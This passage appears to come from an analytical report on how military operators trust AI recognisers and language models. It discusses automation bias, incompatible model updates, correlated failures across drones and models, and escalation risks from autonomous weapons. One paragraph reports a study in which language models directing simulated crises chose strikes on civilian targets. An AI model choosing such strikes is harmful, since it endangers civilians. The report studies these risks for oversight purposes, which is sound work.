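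The more harm a mistake would do, the more certain an operator needs to be before accepting the model's answer. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the operator should accept only when the probability that the answer is right is above k/(k + 1), which is 80 percent for k = 4 and 99 percent for k = 99. The model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its identification of a particular vehicle meets that threshold, because the model may be right 99 percent of the time in deserts and 20 percent of the time in snow.

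Safe use therefore depends mainly on knowing where a system fails, though the other kinds of knowledge still help. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 did not know how a battery in automatic mode would respond, which was part of its ordinary behaviour. An engineer who knows that a recogniser was trained on desert video can guess that snow will confuse it. But that guess is useful because it predicts a failure, and a tester who had tried the model on snow could give the operator the same warning without knowing the reason.

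### How operators learn the limits

Operators learn a system's limits from instructors, from the outcomes of earlier cases, and by assuming that similar cases will turn out alike. Workers in the Marvin game had no instructor. One worker's AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money by trusting it on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, the worker had mostly learned that colour made no difference. Workers did better when a simple rule described Marvin's mistakes and when the rule had no exceptions. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so their results may overstate how quickly people learn.

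Instructors can teach only the limits that testers have found, but teaching these can still help a lot. In Ukraine in 2022, a one-sentence warning that the model did not recognise tanks in snow would have saved analysts much trouble. But instructors sometimes leave out even known limits, as the US Army did with the Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft.

Similarity is a poor guide to when a learned system will fail, because its errors are often unlike human errors. Suppose two images look the same to an analyst, but the system is right about one and wrong about the other. The analyst has to predict the same result for both, so one prediction will be wrong however much experience the analyst gains.

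Feedback came after every round of the game, but in war it is rare and one-sided. If an analyst wrongly rejects a real tank, nobody attacks it and the analyst may never hear of the mistake. Mistaken strikes can be hard to recognise too. Suppose one image in 100 shows a fuel tanker, the model mislabels half of these, and the analyst eventually learns the truth about one image in 20. The analyst will then hear of one such mistake per 4,000 images on average. At 500 images a day, that is one every eight days, and the analyst may need several to see a pattern.

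### When a better model makes the team worse

Suppliers can also change a system's limits after an operator has learned them. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same researchers updated Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. Some workers received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, a Marvin that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. Compatible updates raised scores. Other workers received an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on objects it had previously judged correctly. Those workers scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to learn its limits again.

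The payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose a worker has learned the old version's limits perfectly, and all of the new version's mistakes are on objects the old one got right.

| Marvin, per 100 objects | Advice accepted | Right | Wrong | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 80% accurate | 80 | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| Compatible update, old habits | 80 | 80 | 0 | 320 cents |
| Incompatible update, old habits | 80 | 65 | 15 | 20 cents |
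| Either update, new limits learned | 85 | 85 | 0 | 340 cents |

Every 100 objects judged with old habits cost the worker 300 cents. Once the worker has learned the new limits, the better version earns only 20 cents more per 100 objects than the old one, so it takes 1,500 objects to make up that loss. If another incompatible update arrives before then, the worker would have done better with the old version. This is the worst case, and the workers in the experiment adapted sooner. But whenever mistakes do much more harm than successes do good, a short period of misplaced trust can cancel the gains from a long period of slightly better performance.

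Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the worst case above, it is 65 out of 80, or 81 percent. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new classifier performed better in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 percent. Few suppliers would increase their data 25-fold in one step, so most real updates are probably more compatible than these.

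Developers can reduce the problem by training the new model to minimise

L + λD,

where L is the usual error, D is an additional penalty for error on cases the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The researchers found that developers could often gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, though high compatibility cost more. A military buyer could write such a requirement into a contract, or at least ask for a list of test images on which the new version fails and the old one did not.

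Changing suppliers can move the limits further. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had language models direct countries in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but the problem of moving between models remains. When the Pentagon transferred most of its classified work away from Claude in 2026, users who had learned Claude's weak points had to start again with another model. If the Pentagon does field new models within 30 days of release, users will have to start again often.

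### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

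More accurate software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Accidents need not increase, because more accurate software also makes fewer mistakes. If software is wrong 10 percent of the time and operators catch four mistakes in five, 2 percent of its outputs are uncaught mistakes. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time and operators catch nothing, the figure is 1 percent. The danger comes when conditions change. If snow raises the error rate from 1 to 40 percent and operators have stopped checking, 40 percent of outputs are uncaught mistakes.

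Undue distrust may be more common than undue trust. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found people relied on AI too little more often than too much, though the balance depended heavily on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found both problems. Clinicians sometimes accepted wrong recommendations, and in other studies they lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the system was still performing as well as expected.

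Clear military examples of distrust are rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew acted against correct information from the ship's Aegis system in 1988. But the crew may have misread the display, in which case distrust does little to explain their actions.

### Civilians, cadets and senior officers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on military identification, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively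 tested or still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for people with a little more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice questions right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

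In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

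The real gap may be wider, because cadets probably started with the right answer more often and so had more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They got 77 percent of the practice questions right, compared with 52 percent for the public.

The same paper reports that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The totals behind this figure match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues warn that the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

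Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to the description. The researchers take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the trust is well judged only if the description is true, and in the experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Officers who respond to claims about testing need somebody independent to check those claims.

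Participants in these experiments also couldn't have learned the AI's limits, because its mistakes were random. The cadets' results are encouraging on how ready people are to trust an unfamiliar machine, but the experiments don't show how well a soldier would come to know a particular recogniser over months of use.

The evidence on senior officers is about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent in a strike system with no human to hold accountable. These preferences are sensible, but what officers say about trust may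 not predict what they do in practice.

Tiredness affects judgement in ways such surveys miss. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms.

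### When explanations help

An AI's explanation may not help a user decide whether to trust it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate than when users saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Language models may make this worse, because they can produce a fluent explanation for a bad answer as easily as for a good one.

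Explanations can also leave users less certain. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that heatmaps, which highlight the areas of an image that influenced the AI, tended to make users unsure of their diagnosis. The AI's feedback still improved accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percent among students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. This suggests that skill at the task gives some protection against the AI's errors.

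Explanations are more useful when they give the user something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the designs that work best against automation bias get users to verify the answer independently. If a system labels a vehicle a tank and identifies a gun barrel at the upper left, an analyst can look for the barrel. A general statement that the vehicle resembles armour makes the label sound better without giving the analyst anything specific to check.

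Users can also benefit from information about the AI's failures. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short notes on how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The warning about tanks in snow would be one such note. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people worked with two image classifiers that were both 80 percent accurate. One of them also estimated its own competence and requested help when needed. In the first round, people trusted that classifier about 34 percent more and were less likely to rely on it too much or too little. Only eight people took part in each round, so the idea is promising but not established.

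### Two reports from the field

The artillery targeter who told Katrina Manson about clicking "accept" again and again had at first been sceptical of Maven, according to GZERO Media. This is a summary of one person's account, and the clicks alone don't show why the targeter kept accepting. The targeter may have checked many labels, found them right and reasonably stopped worrying, or may have stopped checking because the targets came too fast and nothing visibly went wrong.

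A commander could measure how often a targeter accepts wrong labels by slipping some into the stream, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest the milder measure of watching operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. That would catch an operator who accepts every label, but wouldn't show whether the operator was wrong to accept them.

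Using a system for a long time may also change how operators judge cases without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake after they stopped using it. If the same happens to analysts, a reviewer who has used a model for a year may be a less independent check on it than a newcomer.

The other report concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Press accounts said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target, which the Israeli military disputes. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

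Twenty seconds is long enough for some checks. The cadets could identify an aircraft in ten seconds or less because they knew which features to look for. But nobody can establish in 20 seconds whether a named person belongs to an armed group, so if the disputed accounts are right, reviewers could have caught only the most obvious mistakes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important judgement came earlier, when commanders chose a confidence level. That judgement was sound only if they knew how often the system was wrong at that level.

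### Pilots, dogs and medicines

Defenders of opaque systems can reply that armed forces already trust many things they can't explain. No commander can say how a pilot's brain turns the view from a cockpit into a decision, and pilots' own accounts of their reasons may be wrong. Handlers rely on dogs to find explosives without knowing which traces in the air the dogs respond to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. Most patients would sensibly prefer a drug that did well in trials, even with no known mechanism, to an untested one with an elegant mechanism. Defenders can conclude that a recogniser's opacity shouldn't matter if it has a good track record.

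Operators don't need to understand how a system works internally, but its track record is evidence about the next case only if the system still behaves as it did, someone found out when it was wrong, and the next case resembles the earlier ones.

| | Does it still behave the same way? | Do users learn of its errors? | Do new cases resemble old ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Mostly, and changes are gradual | Yes, through test flights and debriefings | Usually, and training covers many emergencies |
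| Explosives dog | Mostly, with practice | Yes, handlers hide samples for it to find | Yes, for explosives it has practised on |
| Medicine | Yes, each pill has the same ingredients | Yes, through trials and reports of side effects | Yes, for patients like those in the trials |
| Recogniser with fixed parameters, in a familiar region | Yes | Only if somebody checks accepted labels | Until the season or the enemy's tactics change |
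| Language model that a supplier often replaces | No | Often not, since a false answer can read like a true one | It depends on the question |

People can also read the behaviour of pilots and dogs, an advantage the table leaves out. A commander has a lifetime's experience of other people and can often see that a pilot is tired or frightened. A good handler notices when a dog has lost interest. A recogniser may give no such sign when it is operating outside its limits.

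The recogniser with fixed parameters could pass this test. A force would have to keep one version in service for some time, check a random sample of accepted labels, and start a new record whenever the region or season changed. When real errors are rare, analysts could practise regularly on images with known answers, including some that the current model gets wrong, just as handlers check a dog's reliability without waiting for a real bomb.

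The reply is much weaker for a language model that changes every few months, because most of its record belongs to earlier versions. It is weakest for a drone that selects its own target while out of radio contact, on the first day of a war in a new place. Even if the drone has been reliable elsewhere, the conditions are new, and nobody may see what it hits.

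## Correlated failure when many units share one model

Correlated failure is the failure of many units at once, or in the same way, because of a shared cause. If one drone's recogniser misses a tank under netting, every other drone that carries the same parameters is likely to miss it too. Engineers call this common-mode failure when the units all fail in the same way, which in software means that several programs give the same wrong output for the same input.

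### What the units share

| Shared | How units come to fail together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every copy mislabels the same image | Two drones of one type both take a lorry for a tank |
| Training data | Different models have the same gaps | Two companies train on desert video, and both models do badly in snow |
| Supplier | One company's mistake or decision reaches all its customers | A faulty update or a contract dispute |
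| Environment | The same conditions reach all the units at once | Jamming, fog or a new kind of decoy |

A force that buys a second model from another company depends less on one supplier and one set of parameters. But the two models could still fail together, because they will face the same fog and the companies may have trained them on the same satellite pictures.

Units that share a model have identical weaknesses, but they fail together only if they meet the triggering conditions together. A thousand drones looking at unrelated scenes would make scattered mistakes. But when it snows, or the fleet moves to a new region, they all meet the same distribution shift. Ordinary software can also fail this way. Scharre describes the first Pacific deployment of the F-22 fighter, when eight aircraft crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The date line's location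 was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

### A fleet of 1,000 drones

Suppose a force sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on the mission. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the failures are independent.

If they are independent, the chance that no drone fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and ten or more fail only about once in 9 million missions. If a single shared cause accounts for every failure, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 drones fail. Over 500 missions, the chance of at least one such total failure is

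1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

The fleet with the shared cause also looks safer until it fails. Independent drones would produce at least one failure on nearly two missions in three, giving engineers many failures to study. The shared-cause fleet has a 61 percent chance of finishing all 500 missions without a failure. Its commanders could point to 500,000 flights without a failure and, by the earlier 3/n rule, claim with 95 percent confidence that a drone fails less than once in about 170,000 flights. But because the drones fail together, the commanders would have only 500 independent trials, enough to claim less than one failure in about 170 flights. The true rate in this example is 1 in 1,000, so their claim would understate it by a factor of about 170.

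For cases in between, reliability engineers use the beta factor, β, which is the share of each unit's failures that comes from a cause affecting every unit at once. If p is one unit's chance of failing, all the units fail together with a probability of βp, and each also fails independently with a probability of about (1 − β)p.

| β | Chance that all 1,000 fail on one mission | Chance of at least one such mission in 500 |
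|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 39% |

Even a small β, the fraction of failures that affect all units at once, undermines redundancy. If a commander sends two drones to the same target in case one fails, and each drone fails once in 1,000 attempts, both would fail once in a million attempts if their failures were independent. With β at 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, and adding a third drone barely lowers that rate.

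These values of β are only illustrations, because engineers need records of joint failures to estimate β, and a force with a new AI model has none. The beta factor also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, when it might disable 300 drones and leave 700 working. Finally, it treats shared causes as random, but an enemy who finds a pattern of netting that hides tanks from the AI model can put it on every tank the same night.

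### Whether people err differently

A single weapon's damage potential is the harm it can do before someone corrects or stops it. Scharre argues that commanders must also consider the combined damage potential of all autonomous weapons of the same type in use at once, because a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. The worst outcome he considers is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He sees human variety as a protection against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

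Armed forces work hard to make people behave alike. They teach one doctrine, drill the same responses and send the same orders to many units, so a fault in any of these can mislead everyone who follows it. The operators at Davis-Besse in 1977 and at Three Mile Island in 1979 never worked together, but both crews made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust the same software.

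People with the same training seem to differ in how long they persist in a mistake. Someone at Davis-Besse closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, while at Three Mile Island the leak went on for more than two hours. On the night a Patriot destroyed Lieutenant White's F/A-18, Alpha Battery also had a launch order but held its fire. Copies of a model given the same image will all make the same error and repeat it until someone intervenes. Scharre's comparison therefore holds in a weaker form. Soldiers don't fail independently, but they fail less alike than copies of one program do, especially when they have time to think.

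### Programs written independently

Engineers have long hoped to avoid common-mode failure in software by running diverse programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, a computer runs all of them, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

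Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and described the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson is the engineer who later disputed Perrow's view of safeguards.) Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

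Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared ones. The 27 programmers worked alone and still made many of the same mistakes, so the experiment is evidence about people as well as software.

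Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. If so, small changes in working conditions should do little to prevent these shared mistakes, and a later model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) supports this view. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

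Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and got a similar result (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and got 48 usable programs in three programming languages. On a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

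Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs was about 173. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made but had almost no effect on the mistake that programs shared. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 tests on average, and none failed on more than 419.

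Mixing models reduces correlated failure somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) combined programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Groups of five programs from a mix of models achieved 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, while groups of five from a single model achieved less than 30 percent.

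### Different language models, similar mistakes

Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. One worry is that a job applicant whom the model wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere. A market with many models would seem to avoid this only if the models really differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 language models answered multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

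| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. But the reason two models agree matters little to a user who treats their agreement as confirmation.

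The researchers also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When the employers used various language models, about 20 percent of applicants got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. When the researchers compared the hires with human ratings, employers did worst if they all used one randomly chosen model and best if they used the latest models. The latest models were more alike than a random mixture but also more accurate, so greater accuracy can be worth some loss of diversity.

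The arithmetic of two models shows why. If each is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Switching to a different family helps a little, but halving the error rate helps far more. In the paper's data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 percent for same-family pairs to 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, even though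 the correlation fell.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when independence predicts fewer than one. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

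independent votes. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question, which supports the weaker form of Scharre's argument. The comparison flatters people, however, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so people as a group could never be wrong.

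Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2 percent, that every model got wrong. A standard calculation from the correlations predicted about 2 percent. Some of the 17 may be marking errors, since a program graded the answers and an earlier version of it had misjudged some models. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong, but when 79 of them were asked without options, all the models failed on the same ten. With enough models and a short list of options, at least one usually guesses right. A drone's recogniser picks from a short list of labels, whereas a planning assistant has to write its own answer, so a panel of planning assistants may be more likely than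 a panel of recognisers to all fail together.

None of these experiments used military images or plans, and many of the models tested are now old. The results still give a force good reason to measure how often its models fail together before it relies on their agreement.

### From one supplier to eight

Until May 2026 the Pentagon had authorised only one supplier of frontier AI models for its most highly classified networks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it raised the number to eight on 1 May, after its dispute with Anthropic.

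Using eight suppliers greatly reduces the risk of depending on one. A contract dispute, bankruptcy or outage at one company will usually leave the others working, and the quarrel over Claude had just shown how quickly a government and its only supplier can fall out. Eight suppliers protect much less against mistakes that their models share. If the models' errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, asking all eight the same question would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent votes, and staff in a hurry will often ask only one model.

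Using different models in different commands also limits one company's bad update to part of the force. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of releasing a seriously flawed update in a given quarter. With one supplier, the whole force has a 5 percent chance of getting a flawed model. With eight suppliers that fail independently and share the work equally, the chance of at least one flawed model rises to 34 percent, but each flaw affects only an eighth of the work. The expected harm is the same, as with the drones, but frequent small failures are easier to survive and learn from than rare total ones, provided somebody notices them.

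Using models from several companies requires more testing. If eight companies each update their model every three months, testers have 32 new versions a year to check instead of four. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff or equipment to match the larger number of suppliers. Without enough testing, some commands may end up with a much worse model than others and not know it. For an important decision, one well-tested model may be a better choice than a vote among eight poorly tested ones. In Kohli's experiments, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel.

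### Fleet-wide failures and fleet-wide repairs

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but it included many at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Deleting one file would repair a computer, but many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so people had to fix each of those by hand.

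An important advantage of identical copies is that one fix can repair them all. People are much harder to correct. After 2003 the US Army could install rewritten software in every Patriot battery, but by Hawley's account poor training still led to fratricides in later tests.

However, a fix protects only the systems on which it has been installed. In December 2021 the developers of Log4j, a free component used in a great many Java programs, released a fix for a critical flaw, but attackers soon exploited the flaw on a large scale. Many organisations were slow to install the fix, partly because they did not know which of their programs contained Log4j.

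A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive a fix. An update can also make many units fail at once, as CrowdStrike's did. This risk is especially serious for learned systems, because retraining that corrects one error can introduce another, which the force then installs on every unit it updates.

When one copy fails, users of the others can also take it as a warning. In November 2023 an Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed off Japan and killed eight American airmen. A week later the US military grounded all its Ospreys, several hundred aircraft (Copp, 2023, *US military grounds entire fleet of Osprey aircraft*). It did so because early evidence pointed to a fault in the aircraft rather than a mistake by the crew. Investigators did not yet know what had failed, but every Osprey might have the same fault.

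The warning was valuable, but it left the military unable to use any of the fleet. During a war, a force that relied on one recogniser would face the same choice between using a model it no longer trusted and having none. A second supplier would then be useful even if its model made many of the same mistakes, because commanders could switch to that model while engineers looked for the fault.

Commanders can make such warnings more likely by sending a few copies first, such as ten of the 1,000 drones above. If a shared cause were present, all ten would fail. Independent failures would produce that result about once in 10³⁰ missions, so commanders would know to hold back the other 990. The delay gives the enemy time to react, and the method works only if someone can see that the first ten have failed, so drones that hit the wrong vehicles while out of radio contact would give no warning.

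## Speed, interaction and the damage done before anyone can intervene

Commanders who send a few drones ahead of the rest need time to learn from the first failures, but in a tightly coupled system, a weapon can do most of its damage before people know something is wrong.

### Four weapons with one seeker

Damage potential, the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do before someone stops it, has several parts in Scharre's account: the warhead and type of target, the speed of engagement, the number of shots, the weapon's reach, and the delay before correction. A rough formula is

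damage potential = h × min(M, r × T),

where h is the harm from one wrong shot, M the number of shots on board, r the number of wrong shots per minute, and T the minutes that pass before someone stops the weapon. Range and endurance matter because a weapon that searches more ground for longer finds more wrong targets. If a weapon carries 20 missiles, fires two a minute and has a supervisor who needs three minutes to react, it fires six wrong shots. If it carries only four, it runs out before the supervisor acts.

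Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew already knows or suspects. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours and dives on a radar it finds. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and return to base. One sends a person a picture of each target and waits for approval before firing, while the other fires without approval.

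All four could use the same seeker. Suppose a fault makes it treat friendly radars as enemy ones, and a searching weapon meets a friendly radar every half hour on average. The search times below are Scharre's, using the low end of his 8 to 24 hours for the drones. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Weapon | Search time | Friendly radars met, on average | Most it could hit before a person can stop it |
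|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 0.15 | 1 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 5 | 1 |
| Drone that needs approval | 8 hours | 16 | 1 |
| Fully autonomous drone with four missiles | 8 hours | 16 | 4 |

The HARM has at most about a 14 percent chance of meeting a friendly radar, and its narrow field of view makes the actual chance lower. The Harpy's chance is over 99 percent, even if its warhead is no bigger than the HARM's. Operators can stop launching Harpies after the first mistake, but they may be unable to recall those already in the air, so a salvo of ten could hit ten friendly radars.

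An operator can approve a mistaken first shot, as happened when a Patriot destroyed the Tornado in 2003. The 1 in the third row depends on the controller learning of the mistake before approving another target, which may not happen if nobody can see what the missile hit.

A military could also send a recoverable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, whereas launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force. Scharre points out that if the drone needs no approval to fire, its owners may have delegated to it the decision to start hostilities.

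### Rivals that nobody can test together

A force can test its own weapons against each other and against a mock enemy, but not against the enemy's real software. Neither side will share its code, because an opponent who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it. Updates make the problem worse. If each side changes its software every three months, at different times, eight new and untested combinations of software will meet in the field each year.

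Such pairings have already caused damage in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10 percent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The official report by two American regulators traced the "flash crash" to one investor's program, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. A sale that would normally have taken hours took 20 minutes. The futures price stopped falling after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

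Outside researchers disputed this account. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders before the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, as in a normal accident. In all of these accounts, automated trading at least made the fall worse.

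Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. The pauses give people time to intervene before one fall causes the next. Sudden falls still happen. A handful of breakers trip on an average day, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

### The argument for a flash war

Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which two sides' autonomous weapons fire on each other and turn an incident into a battle before any leader knows about it. For this to happen, the weapons must return fire without human approval, each shot must draw more than one in reply on average, and the exchange must move faster than people can intervene.

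Rules about when a weapon may return fire can matter as much as its speed. Suppose each shot draws an average of 1.5 shots in reply, and leaders need five minutes to order a halt. If a round of replies takes 30 seconds, the two sides fire about 171 shots over ten rounds before the order comes. If a round takes five minutes, they fire two or three. But if each shot draws only half a shot in reply on average, the exchange ends after about two shots, however fast the machines are.

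The comparison with markets fails in several ways. An exchange can pause trading for everyone at once, but as Scharre writes, war has no arbiter to call "time out", and a side that pauses alone may lose its forces. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the worst trades after the 2010 crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, missiles take time to fly, and launchers run out of missiles. These limits, which trading programs don't face, are a good reason to doubt that a flash war could start between distant forces at peace. They are less reassuring when rival ships are already within range of each other in a crisis. Radar can detect a launch well before the missile arrives, so a system that responds to launches rather than hits can fire back within seconds. Jamming and cyber attacks take almost no time to reach their targets.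 No flash war has happened, and the argument that one could happen rests on analogy and on reasoning about timing like this.

### Teams of AI agents that check less

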